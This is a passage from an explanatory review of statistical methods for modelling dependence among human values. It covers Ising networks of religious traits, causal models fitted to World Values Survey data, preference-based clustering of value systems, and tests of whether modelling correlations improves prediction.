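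Many records lack some answers. Poulsen and DeDeo replace each incomplete record with all its possible completions, so a record with two gaps becomes four complete ones. They weight each completion by its probability under the current model, and recalculate the weights as the links change. In the same simulations, adding 128 records with a quarter of their answers missing reduced the divergence from 0.56 to 0.44. Complete records would have reduced it to 0.34. The common method of filling each gap with the most frequent answer raised it to 0.58, and also makes poorly documented cultures look like well-documented ones.

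In the simulations, however, answers were missing at random. In the historical record, whether an answer survives can depend on the answer itself, because a stone monument leaves more evidence than a ritual in the home. Poulsen and DeDeo also kept only groups with at most five missing answers, which favours well-documented religions.

### Correlations that the links explain

Some of the strongest correlations in the religious data correspond to direct links, such as those between belief in supernatural monitoring and belief in supernatural punishment, and between large-scale and small-scale rituals. Monumental architecture and special treatment of corpses also correlate strongly, but in the fitted network other traits account for the correlation, as B accounts for the correlation between A and C in the chain.

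The biases can differ from the raw frequencies in a similar way. Grave goods are rare in the data, yet their bias is slightly positive. Poulsen and DeDeo attribute their rarity partly to a conflict with written scriptures. Suppose that grave goods have a bias of 0.1, scriptures have a bias of 1, and the link between them is −0.5. The link would lower the share of groups with grave goods from 55% to 37%, because most groups have scriptures.

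The network can also estimate unknown traits from known ones. The expert on the archaic cults of Sparta recorded that nobody knows whether they practised child sacrifice or required small-scale rituals. From the cults' other traits, the network estimates a probability below 2% for child sacrifice and about 80% for small-scale rituals. No one can check these two estimates, but researchers could test the method by hiding known answers and having the network predict them.

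### Several coherent combinations

Poulsen and DeDeo call the probabilities of all the combinations of answers a landscape. A peak is a combination that becomes less probable if any one answer changes, and a valley is one with more probable neighbours.

The probability distribution of a small network can have more than one peak. Suppose that three values all have links of 0.5 with one another and no biases. Three yeses has a probability of 36%, and so does three noes, while each of the six mixed combinations has less than 5%. Both peaks are coherent, in the sense that every answer makes the other two more likely. But the average for each value is 50% yes, which describes neither peak. A normal distribution with the same averages and correlations has its only peak at the average, so its most typical position is the middle one.

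If people's values have this structure, a population can contain several coherent value systems, and averaging them can produce one that hardly anybody holds. Moving from one system to another may also require passing through combinations of values that fit together badly. In the example, changing one answer at a peak gives a combination about a seventh as probable.

In the religious data, the 150 most probable combinations hold 46% of the total probability. Almost all of that 46% lies in three groups of combinations. The largest group has monuments, scriptures and required small-scale rituals, and its probability is concentrated on a few peaks. It includes ancient Egyptian religion, the Cistercians and Islam in the Indonesian region of Aceh. The second group includes many Protestant churches and spreads its probability more evenly, which Poulsen and DeDeo compare to a floodplain. The third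 group has grave goods but few scriptures, and includes the religions of Mesopotamia.

The Free Methodist Church is on a peak. Jehovah's Witnesses have a more probable combination of answers, which differs from the church's in two answers, but changing either of these alone would make the church's combination less probable. The Roman Imperial Cult is in a valley, and the model gives it a higher probability with scriptures than without.

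Poulsen and DeDeo interpret the peaks as combinations that best satisfy social and psychological constraints, but two features of the data are reasons for caution. The database has six entries on ancient Egypt, and four of them have identical answers, which helped to make that combination the third most probable. Related religions also inherit traits from a common ancestor. If one founding movement had two unrelated traits and later split into twenty churches, the fitted network could link those traits even though no constraint connects them. The data also don't determine the number of groups, since the grouping program found eight at its default setting and five at the setting Poulsen and DeDeo preferred.

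### Adding directions to the links

An Ising link has no direction. The correlations in the chain A–B–C would be the same if A influenced B and B influenced C, if the influence ran the other way, or if B influenced both A and C. So researchers can rarely tell what influences what from a survey that questions each person once. Intervening on the values would show the direction. Researchers can do that with language models, and so draw causal graphs of the models' values, but they can't set a person's level of traditionalism.

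Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, try to use differences between countries to recover the direction of influence between values. Suppose that half of the people in one country prize tradition, and that 80% of them also prize conformity, compared with 20% of everyone else. The reverse description fits equally well, with half prizing conformity, and 80% of that half prizing tradition, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a second country, 80% of people prize tradition, and conformity is still prized by 80% of them and 20% of everyone else.

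In the second country, 68% prize conformity. Of these people, 94% prize tradition, compared with 50% of the others. If tradition influences conformity, the two countries differ only in how common tradition is. If conformity influences tradition, they differ both in how common conformity is and in how it affects tradition. A modeller who expects countries to differ in few respects will therefore conclude that tradition influences conformity. That expectation does not come from the data, and the conclusion could be wrong if the countries really differ in both respects.

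Garg and colleagues build this expectation into a model with hidden variables:

- Each respondent has a level from 1 to 3 on each of three hidden variables. Each answer is a baseline plus a contribution from each variable, plus random noise.
- The contributions are the same in every country.
- The variables have a fixed order. The first can influence the other two, and the second can influence the third.
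- A country can change the rule that determines a variable's level. Before seeing the data, the model expects about 10% of these rules to change in a given country, and it rules out very small changes.

The hidden variables start unnamed, so learning the direction of influence means learning which content belongs in each position in the order.

Garg and colleagues fitted the model to 85,851 respondents from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, using 37 questions that at least 99% of people had answered. The first variable affected answers about economic hardship, and the second was mostly age and marital status. The third, which they call cultural conservatism, affected answers about religion, the duty to work and men's claim to jobs. Hardship and demographics both influenced conservatism substantially, by amounts that varied between countries, but hardship had almost no influence on demographics.

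The grouping of the questions is more secure than the directions of the causal links, because it also appeared without the assumption that countries differ in few respects. The directions depend on that assumption, and Garg and colleagues write that without it the causal graph would be "completely arbitrary". Yet the fitted model was only mildly sparse. It often inferred changes in a country's rules, though many were small.

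No model is needed to determine the direction of influence for age, since people's values can't affect when they were born. The direction is less clear for marital status, because conservative people may marry earlier. The method is meant to answer questions such as whether hardship makes people conservative or conservatism affects their income, but the real data provide no way to check its answers to these questions.

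Garg and colleagues tested their model on data simulated from the model itself, for twelve artificial countries with three variables each. They changed nine of the 36 rules, and the model estimated the probability that each rule had changed. These estimates were off by 0.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answering "no change" for every rule would have been off by 0.25. Cautious probabilities add to this error even when they lean the right way, so the model may still have learned something. But the result is weak, given that the data satisfied all the model's assumptions.

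When Garg and colleagues let every country change every rule in the simulations, the model predicted answers better but recovered the hidden variables less accurately. A modeller who wants to know the direction of influence therefore can't just choose the model that predicts best.

The assumption that questions work in the same way everywhere is also doubtful, because researchers dispute whether survey scales are comparable across countries. If a question about work has a different meaning in one country, the model has to treat the resulting difference in answers as a difference between people. The result is also of limited use for modelling couplings among values, because two of the three hidden variables describe people's circumstances, so the model explains a value by hardship and age rather than by other values.

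### Learning groups from preferences

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people agree on what each value means but not on how much it matters. They name the values in advance. Their algorithm then learns one reward function for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each cluster of people. As in LoRe, the reward for an action is a weighted sum of these functions, with positive weights that add up to 1. But LoRe gives each user their own weights, and its functions have no names.

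The algorithm learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. For each pair, a person states which trajectory they prefer overall and which one serves each value better. The answers about each value tie each reward function to its value, so the algorithm cannot mix the functions freely, as it could with overall preferences alone.

The algorithm assigns people to clusters by repeating two steps. It first puts each person in the cluster whose weights best reproduce their overall preferences. It then adjusts the reward functions and the weights to fit the comparisons better, giving priority to the comparisons on single values. Random changes to the clusters help it escape poor solutions. At the same time, it learns a way of acting for each set of weights and asks people to compare the new trajectories this produces.

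Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents in two environments. In one, firefighters weigh following professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, agents weigh getting a car to its destination against safety and comfort. They compared the algorithm with their own earlier one, which makes no new queries, and with an existing method, PbMORL, which learns behaviour for many sets of weights without identifying clusters.

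| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found by the new algorithm | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences predicted: new algorithm | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Preferences predicted: PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Preferences predicted: earlier algorithm | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new algorithm predicted held-out preferences best in both environments, although its lead over PbMORL in the car environment was small. In that environment it used about five clusters for fourteen value systems, so accurate prediction is not evidence that the algorithm has found the true number of value systems. In both environments, the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons, and some clusters with different weights led to the same behaviour.

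Simulated agents answer according to a weighted sum because the researchers programmed them to. The same group's *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that tests on real people's sequences of decisions have not yet been done.

### Three clusters of train travellers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier algorithm on real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. The travellers had not compared the routes on each value, so the researchers derived those comparisons from travel times, fares, changes of train and the gaps between departures.

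A single set of weights for all travellers reproduced 80.7% of their choices, and three clusters reproduced 84.5%, which is about one more choice for every three travellers.

| Cluster | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

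Adding clusters would raise the score somewhat even if the differences between travellers were noise, because the algorithm assigns each traveller to the cluster that best fits their choices, and the score is calculated from those same choices. The algorithm always found as many clusters as the researchers allowed, for limits from two to twelve. They chose three as a compromise between fitting people well and keeping the clusters distinct.

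Trip purpose, which the algorithm had not used, gives the clusters some support. Business trips made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the whole sample, and shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost cluster as overall. But this could mean that the clusters describe trips rather than people, since someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest fare at the weekend.

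A cluster model represents couplings only as differences between clusters, because all members of a cluster have the same weights. If each traveller is assigned their cluster's weights, time and comfort correlate at −0.70 across the sample, cost and comfort at −0.59, and time and cost at −0.16. These correlations average −0.48. Correlations among three weights with equal variance and a fixed total must average −0.5, so most of this apparent conflict is not evidence about the travellers.

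### People who fit no cluster

The models differ in what they assume about dependence, and this affects how they treat someone with an unusual combination of values.

| Model | Form of dependence | Someone with an unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix | Smooth: a higher weight on one value shifts the expected weight on another in proportion | Gets their own weights, pulled towards what is usual in the group |
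| Ising network | Local: links between pairs of yes-or-no answers | Keeps their known answers, but gets the usual links for the missing ones |
| Latent causal model | Stepwise: a few hidden variables, with earlier ones influencing later ones | Gets a probability for each of 27 combinations of levels |
| Clusters | Discrete: a few types with fixed weights | Gets the weights of the cluster that fits least badly |

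The last case can produce large errors. Suppose one cluster puts a weight of 0.9 on tradition and 0.1 on security, another does the reverse, and a person weights both at 0.5. Option a serves tradition by 1 and security by 4, and option b serves tradition by 3 and security by 1. This person prefers a, by 2.5 to 2.0. The model would predict this correctly if it assigned the person to the security cluster, but if it assigned them to the tradition cluster, it would predict a clear preference for b, by 2.8 to 1.3. The person is equally far from both clusters, so the prediction depends on a few chance answers.

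Assigning people to clusters by probability would help this person, because equal shares of the two clusters average to the right weights. It would not help someone who puts most weight on a value that no cluster weights heavily, since an average of the clusters' weights always lies between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume near-consensus about what serves each value. Their model will therefore fit a person who understands safety differently from everyone else badly, whatever weights the algorithm gives them.

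People can inspect clusters, and estimating a cluster's weights takes few answers from each member. Clusters suit populations with real gaps between types, but the evidence on national cultures did not show such gaps. A modeller who suspects both types and gradual variation can give each cluster its own covariance matrix, so that members differ around the cluster's average. With three clusters and ten values, this takes 165 variances and covariances instead of 55, and each cluster's share must be estimated from only part of the data.

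## When should modelling couplings improve a prediction?

Covariance matrices, networks and clusters all use couplings to let information about one of a person's values change the model's estimate of another. How much this helps depends mainly on how much information the model already has about the second value.

### Two values correlated at 0.5

Suppose two values, A and B, follow a normal distribution in some population, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and correlate at r = 0.5. With no data about a person, a model's best estimate of their B is 0, and the average squared error of that estimate (the error variance) is 1. Given the person's exact A, the best estimate of B is 0.5 × A, and the error variance falls to 1 − r² = 0.75.

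This is a modest improvement. The typical error (the square root of the error variance) falls from 1 to 0.87. If the model only has to predict whether the person is above or below average on B, using only whether they are above or below average on A, it is right two thirds of the time instead of half.

In practice a model has answers and not exact values. Let each answer equal the person's true value plus random noise with variance s. After an answer about A, the error variance on B is:

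1 − r² / (1 + s)

With s = 1, as much of the variation in answers comes from noise as from real differences, and the error variance on B is 0.875. Now suppose the person also answers a question about B. An answer with noise variance s reduces an error variance of p to:

ps / (p + s)

A model that ignores A starts from p = 1, and the answer about B reduces its error variance to 0.50. A model that uses the coupling starts from p = 0.875 and reaches 0.875/1.875 = 0.467. With more accurate answers (s = 0.1), the coupling lowers p to 0.773, and the answer about B then reduces the error variance to 0.0885, compared with 0.0909 without the coupling.

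| What the model knows about the person | Error variance on B, ignoring A | Error variance on B, using A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A exactly, nothing about B | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| An answer about A (noise 1), nothing about B | 1 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| Answers about both (noise 1) | 0.50 | 0.467 | 6.7% |
| Answers about both (noise 0.1) | 0.0909 | 0.0885 | 2.6% |

Even knowing A exactly improves the prediction of B less than one noisy answer about B does, because it leaves an error variance of 0.75 and the answer leaves 0.50. Knowing more values helps, but if ten values all correlate with one another at 0.5 and the model knows nine of them exactly, the error variance on the tenth is still 0.55. Stronger couplings reduce the error more. Rudnev and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.73 between openness and conservation, and at that strength, knowing one exactly leaves an error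 variance of 0.47 on the other.

Modelling couplings is most useful when the model has little data on a person, such as a new user who has made three choices or a respondent whose survey left out the questions about tradition. If a person has answered ten questions about each value, modelling the couplings will hardly change the estimates.

### Regressions with the same predictors

A modeller may also hope that couplings will improve estimates about a population, such as how much tradition and conformity rise with age. The usual approach fits a separate regression for each value. In 1962 the economist Arnold Zellner proposed fitting such regressions jointly, using the correlations between their residuals, the parts of people's scores that the predictors don't explain. He called them "seemingly unrelated regressions" because they look separate despite these correlations.

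Joint fitting makes no difference, however, when every regression has the same predictors and every person has a score on every value. Let X be the table of predictors and Y the table of scores, with a column for each value. Pollock, in *Seemingly Unrelated Regressions*, shows that the covariance matrix of the residuals then cancels out of the joint estimate, which leaves:

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

If the regressions for conformity and tradition have the same predictors, the joint method gives the same conformity coefficients as ordinary least squares applied to one value at a time. The joint method adjusts each person's conformity score by a multiple of their residual on tradition. Least squares has already made that residual uncorrelated with every predictor, so the adjustment can't change any of the conformity coefficients.

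WorldValuesBench comes close to this situation because it pairs a person's background with one value question at a time, using the same background variables for every question. On this test, a linear model fitted to complete answers would gain nothing from estimating the values jointly.

Missing answers change the result. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a question about A, only a random 100 of them also answer one about B, and the scores again have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The average of the 100 answers about B has a sampling variance of 1/100 = 0.01. If those 100 people happen to score above the other respondents on A, they probably score too high on B as well, so the modeller can correct for this:

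corrected average of B = average of B among the 100 + 0.5 × (average of A among all 1,000 − average of A among the 100)

The sampling variance falls to 0.75/100 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.00775, as if about 129 people had answered the question about B. Joint fitting can also help when the regressions have different predictors, or when a prior links the coefficients for different values.

The equivalence concerns coefficients and averages, so it is consistent with the first row of the table, where the model predicts a particular person's B from that person's known A.

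### Single answers and whole profiles

The benefit of a coupling also depends on how the modeller scores the predictions. Machine learning researchers have studied this in multi-label classification, where a model assigns several yes-or-no labels to each case, such as the topics of a news article. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) analyses two common scores. Hamming loss is the share of labels that the model gets wrong. Subset 0/1 loss counts a case's whole set of labels as wrong if any label in it is wrong.

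Suppose a model correctly assigns a 20% probability to a particular person supporting both policy A and policy B, 40% to their supporting only A, 35% to only B and 5% to neither. The probability that they support A is then 60%, and for B it is 55%.

| Prediction | Expected number of correct answers (out of 2) | Chance that both are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 1.15 | 20% |
| Supports A only | 1.05 | 40% |
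| Supports B only | 0.95 | 35% |
| Supports neither | 0.85 | 5% |

The model should predict support for both policies if the aim is to get as many single answers right as possible, and the 60% and 55% probabilities are enough to make that prediction. It should predict support for A only if the aim is to get the whole combination right, but those two probabilities aren't enough to determine that. When each answer counts separately, a model with the correct probability for each label makes the best possible predictions, however strongly the labels depend on one another.

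"Correct" here means correct given all the model's inputs about the person. If the person's view of A is an input, the correct probability for B takes that view into account, so a coupling between A and B still matters when B is the target. Under Hamming loss, a model can ignore only the dependence that remains among the targets after conditioning on all the inputs. *Bayes-Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* calls this conditional dependence, to distinguish it from the dependence between labels across all cases.

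A model that represents couplings may still predict single answers better, either because it estimates each probability more accurately from limited data or simply because it is more flexible than the model it is compared with. Dembczyński and colleagues object that researchers routinely credit such gains to label dependence.

Most uses of a value model fall between the two scores. Simulating a person for an opinion study requires a plausible whole profile, while ranking two responses may involve only two or three values. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) proposes a family of scores with Hamming loss at one extreme and subset 0/1 loss at the other. A modeller could use an intermediate score to check whether a model gets small groups of values right together.

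### The cost of a wrong correlation

So far the model has known the true correlation. In practice it uses an estimate, r̂, and predicts B as r̂ × A. If it knows A exactly and nothing about B, the error variance is:

1 − r² + (r̂ − r)²

Using the coupling can improve the prediction by at most r², and misestimating the correlation reduces that gain by (r̂ − r)². Using the coupling therefore beats ignoring it only if the estimate r̂ has the same sign as the true correlation r and is less than twice its size.

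With data on 100 people, the estimated correlation between two unrelated values is typically off by about 0.1, so the average penalty for including it is about 0.01. The gain from including a true correlation of 0.1 is also 0.01, so a correlation of that size is barely worth using with 100 people. The break-even correlation is roughly 1/√n for n people, or about 0.03 for 1,000.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values, so adding values produces more false couplings. In a sample of 100 people, about two of the 45 pairs among ten unrelated values would show a correlation beyond ±0.2 by chance, as would about eight of the 171 pairs among nineteen unrelated values.

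A model that uses many values at once pays for all of them. In the example of ten values that correlate at 0.5, the nine known values reduced the error variance on the tenth to 0.55. But if the modeller has to estimate the nine regression weights by least squares from n people, the error variance for a new person averages:

0.55 × (1 + 9 / (n − 10))

This is 0.605 with 100 people but 1.045 with 20, which is worse than ignoring the other nine values, even though every coupling is real and fairly strong. Models with few latent factors and priors that favour weak correlations help by limiting how closely the weights can fit the noise.

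More data doesn't help if the correlation is accurate for the pooled population but wrong for the people the model applies it to. Suppose the pooled correlation is 0.5, and the values have the same averages and variances in every subgroup.

| True correlation in the subgroup | Error variance, ignoring A | Error variance, using the pooled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
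| −0.3 | 1 | 1.55 |

Using the pooled correlation improves predictions only in subgroups whose own correlation is above 0.25, half the pooled value. Correlations can differ this much between samples. The correlation between openness and self-enhancement ranged from −0.36 to 0.60 in the samples that Rudnev and colleagues combined. Pooling countries can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them.

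Direct answers about a value reduce both the benefit of a correct coupling and the harm from a wrong one. If the person has also answered about B with a noise variance of 1, assuming a correlation of 0.5 when the true one is zero raises the error variance from 0.50 to 0.54.

### Values that the options never separate

More data on a person can't separate the weights of two values that always go together in the options, as self-direction and stimulation might.

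*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an example with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 segments. Each driver weighs three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). Faster roads score lower on comfort. Drivers always choose the route with the best weighted sum of the three values, and the algorithm searches for weights that reproduce their routes.

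For a driver with weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, the algorithm learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Yet these weights reproduced the driver's routes exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Faster roads also used less fuel in the simulation, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort often takes the same roads as one who also wants to save fuel.

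The results for other drivers show how little we can learn about a driver's weights from the routes. Three of the ten drivers put 0.33 on comfort. One of them gave all the rest to efficiency, one gave it all to sustainability, and one split it equally. Their routes had almost the same average fuel use, comfort and travel time, and the differences were well within the variation in the samples.

The researchers gave the algorithm each driver's complete rule for choosing roads, so observing these drivers for longer would not have helped. A covariance matrix of weights across drivers could be used to guess how a driver divides the weight between fuel and time, but the driver's own routes could hardly correct a wrong guess.

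The researchers attribute the mismatch to the correlation between the values, but the drivers' consistency probably contributes too. Someone who always takes the best route reveals which route is best but not by how much, so small changes in the weights may not change any of their choices. In the study's other simulation, firefighters chose better actions more often but not always, so how often they chose each action also indicated how much better it was. In that simulation, the algorithm recovered the weights to three decimal places when it had the correct reward functions. But the firefighters' two values also conflicted more, so comparing the two simulations can't show how much each factor matters.

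Wrong weights may do no harm as long as the options stay the same. When the researchers tested the learned weights on random pairs of routes, including poor ones that the driver would never take, the weights learned for the first driver predicted 95.0% of preferences correctly, the lowest figure among the ten drivers. A new kind of option could cause larger errors. Suppose a new road uses one unit less fuel than an existing one, takes a quarter of a unit more time and is equally comfortable. Under the learned weights, the new road scores higher by 0.148 − 0.112 = 0.036, but this driver, who gives fuel no weight, would avoid it.

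Confounded options can also create false couplings. When the algorithm overestimated the weight on sustainability, it usually underestimated the weight on efficiency, and vice versa. A researcher who correlated the learned weights across many drivers could therefore find a conflict between the two values that comes only from these estimation errors.

### Does value learning need few dimensions?

If a few latent factors produced most of the variation in people's values, the values would be strongly coupled, and a few answers would reveal a lot about a person. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on an online forum, makes the stronger claim that machines can learn human values only because evolution compressed motivation into a few channels. It argues that values with many independent dimensions would require an impossible amount of data to learn.

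The argument relies on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm watches an expert act and looks for a way of acting that serves the expert's unknown goals about as well. It assumes that the reward in each situation is a weighted sum of k known features, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The theorem guarantees success with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies:

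m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the total reward may fall short of the expert's. The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and compares 10 dimensions with 1,000.

| Setting | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
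| Either γ, shortfall of 10% of the maximum total reward | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

The post concludes from the first two rows that 20 billion demonstrations would be out of reach, but that about 200 times fewer might be feasible. The theorem limits the reward to 1 per step, so the total can reach 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An ε of 0.1, which the post describes as a 10% tolerance, is therefore only 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the requirement for 1,000 dimensions falls from 21 billion demonstrations to 2.1 million, as the last row shows.

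The post also treats these numbers as necessary, but under the theorem they are only sufficient. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated grid with 64 features and a γ of 0.99. With the post's settings, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this grid, but a few were enough to come close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulation with 15 features, the algorithm imitated each of five driving styles from two minutes of driving.

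The factor of about 200 also depends on a loose step in the proof. The original proof bounds the combined error across all features, which grows with their number. But if the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error on any single feature. The learner then only needs an accurate estimate of each feature's average, and every demonstration provides data on all the features. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire derive a formula for the required number of demonstrations in which k, the number of features, appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 10 to 1,000 features then multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 1.8 instead of 177. They proved this for their own algorithm and believe it also holds for the earlier one.

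The direction of the argument is still reasonable, and the post's stated confidence is only in the direction, not the numbers. When Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which features carried any reward, their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations. The post also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. However, predictions could also level off because the remaining variation is noise or because the model can't represent it.

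The evidence that human values have few dimensions is weaker. The post cites studies in which a few directions inside a language model account for most of the effect of preference training. One reply objects that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", which doesn't mean that a single number could explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. A direction can point to a complicated concept that the model stores elsewhere.

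A small number of dimensions would not be enough to identify someone's values either. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will perform about as well as the expert, but they say it may never recover the expert's reward function. The Shanghai drivers had only three values, and the algorithm reproduced their routes without recovering the weights they gave those values.

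## Do models with couplings beat independent ones in tests?

A fair test of couplings compares two models that differ only in whether they include couplings. Few experiments on human values make this comparison. Kim and colleagues, for instance, never ran their model of Moral Machine players without its covariances. Most comparisons also change something else, such as the amount of data about each person or the size of the model, so a better score can have several causes.

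### Predicting answers from a person's other answers

Each respondent to the World Values Survey answers hundreds of questions, so the data show how well a person's answers predict one another. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) turned 253 of the questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Its data set, IndieValueCatalog, records which statements 93,279 people chose. A coarser version groups answers that express the same general view, and a finer version keeps more of the original options.

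Jiang and colleagues held out 800 people for testing. Each method used 200 of a person's answers to predict their answers to 39 other questions across 13 topics. They averaged the results over three different sets of 39 questions.

| Method | What it knows about the person | Coarser statements | Finer statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 45.37% | 27.87% |
| Majority answer of all respondents | Nothing | 64.95% | 48.70% |
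| Answer of the most similar respondent | 200 answers | 69.83% | 53.51% |
| Majority answer of the most similar respondents | 200 answers | 73.73% | 59.47% |
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 54.79% | 33.06% |
| GPT-4o | Background only | 60.31% | 40.69% |
| GPT-4o | 200 answers | 63.46% | 35.59% |
| Best trained model | 200 answers | 74.74% | 60.60% |

The majority answer uses only the marginal distribution of each question. The method in the fourth row takes the majority among the respondents who share the most answers with the person. If people's answers were independent, respondents who resemble someone on 200 questions would answer the next question like everybody else, so this method could do no better than the overall majority. The gap of 8.8 percentage points on the coarser statements therefore measures coupling among the answers. Using this coupling removes a quarter of the majority answer's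 errors.

Copying the single most similar respondent is less accurate than taking the majority answer among several similar respondents, because one person's answer is noisy. If 70% of the people who resemble someone would agree with a statement, predicting agreement is right 70% of the time, but copying one of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Taking the majority answer also needs a large pool of people. Its accuracy fell to 70.39% when Jiang and colleagues searched 1,600 respondents instead of all of them.

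However, some of this coupling is between questions about the same value dimension. The 39 test questions come from the same topics as many of the 200 known answers, so a method can predict belief in life after death from belief in hell. An independent-factor model could do this too, because it would score a person's religiosity from all the questions about religion. GPT-4o's results suggest that the effect varies by topic. The 200 answers raised its accuracy on religious values from 37.2% to 72.8%, but left its accuracy on economic values at about 58%. Part of the improvement on religion came from correcting a poor default guess.

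Some of the coupling also comes from differences between groups of people, since respondents with similar answers often have similar backgrounds. Jiang and colleagues trained one model to predict answers from background statements, such as a person's age, and another to predict them from other value statements, using the same number of training examples for each. The background model was right 67.4% of the time, about 2.5 points better than always guessing the majority answer. The model using other values was right 73.5% of the time, about 8.5 points better than that baseline. This suggests that most of the gain comes from dependence among values that a model using only background would miss.

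The best trained model started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and scored one point higher than predicting the majority answer of the most similar respondents. Both methods use couplings, so the difference shows only how well each uses them. Jiang and colleagues stress that the model learned from 1,600 people per question and clearly beat the similar-respondents method when both had that number. But they drew a separate sample for each question, so the model may have learned from far more people in total. The model had also been trained on a great deal of text before it saw any survey answers.

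The untrained language models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Ten models scored between 56% and 65% on the coarser statements, and none beat always predicting the majority answer. They used the couplings, since GPT-4o's score rose 5.8 points with a person's first 50 answers and another 2.9 with the next 150. But they lacked information about how common each answer was, which the majority method takes directly from the data.

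Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *DVMap*, in which language models predicted people's survey answers from their backgrounds. GPT-4o was right 48.5% of the time, and two later models, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were right 45.1% and 45.3% of the time. These figures are not comparable with those from IndieValueCatalog, because the questions and answer options differ. Neither of the later models was the strongest of its time, so we can infer little from the test about what the best current models could do.

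### Choice models with and without correlated weights

Economists who study travel and environmental policy can make a cleaner comparison. Their usual model, the mixed logit, gives each person their own weights and assumes that the weights follow a common distribution, as in Kim and colleagues' model. Economists fit it either with a full covariance matrix or with every covariance set to zero, and can keep everything else the same. Mariel and Meyerhoff (2018) discuss this choice for applied work in *A More Flexible Model or Simply More Effort?*

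The correlated model always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as the independent model, which is the special case where all covariances are zero. A better fit therefore matters only if the gain is larger than chance would produce. With six weights, the correlated model has 15 extra covariances to estimate. If the true covariances are all zero, twice the gain in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choices) still averages about 15 in large samples. It exceeds 25 in only one sample in twenty, so a value above 25 is evidence of real correlation.

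A model can fit better without predicting new people's choices much better. Suppose one option serves each of two values by one unit more than the alternative does, and the weights people place on each value have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. About 68% of people choose that option if the weights are uncorrelated, and about 66% if their correlation is 0.5, because people then differ more in how much they like it. A test on new people's single choices would need a large sample to detect a difference this small. Correlations help more when the model is given some of a person's choices and predicts the rest.

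They can matter a great deal for estimated trade-offs. Economists often want to know how much people would pay for something, such as cleaner water, which is the weight on clean water divided by the weight on cost. Suppose that the logarithms of both weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is:

0.64 + 0.64 − 2 × r × 0.64

Here r is the correlation between the two logarithms. Someone at the 90th percentile would pay 4.3 times as much as the median person if r = 0, and 2.1 times as much if r = 0.75. The median is the same in both cases, but the average falls from 1.9 to 1.2 times the median. A model that wrongly assumes independence would therefore overstate both the disagreement among people and the average amount they would pay.

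The meaning of the correlations is less clear. Some respondents choose more consistently than others, and in a logistic model greater consistency appears as larger weights on everything. Suppose two underlying weights are independent, each with an average and a variance of 1, and a person's consistency multiplies both. If consistency has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the resulting weights correlate at 0.25. Hess and Train (2017) show in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that none of the usual choice models can separate this effect from other sources of correlation. The effect is much the same as that of a habit of giving high answers in questionnaires. Modellers can use the correlation to predict choices whatever its source, but they can't treat it as evidence that people who care more about one value also care more about the other.

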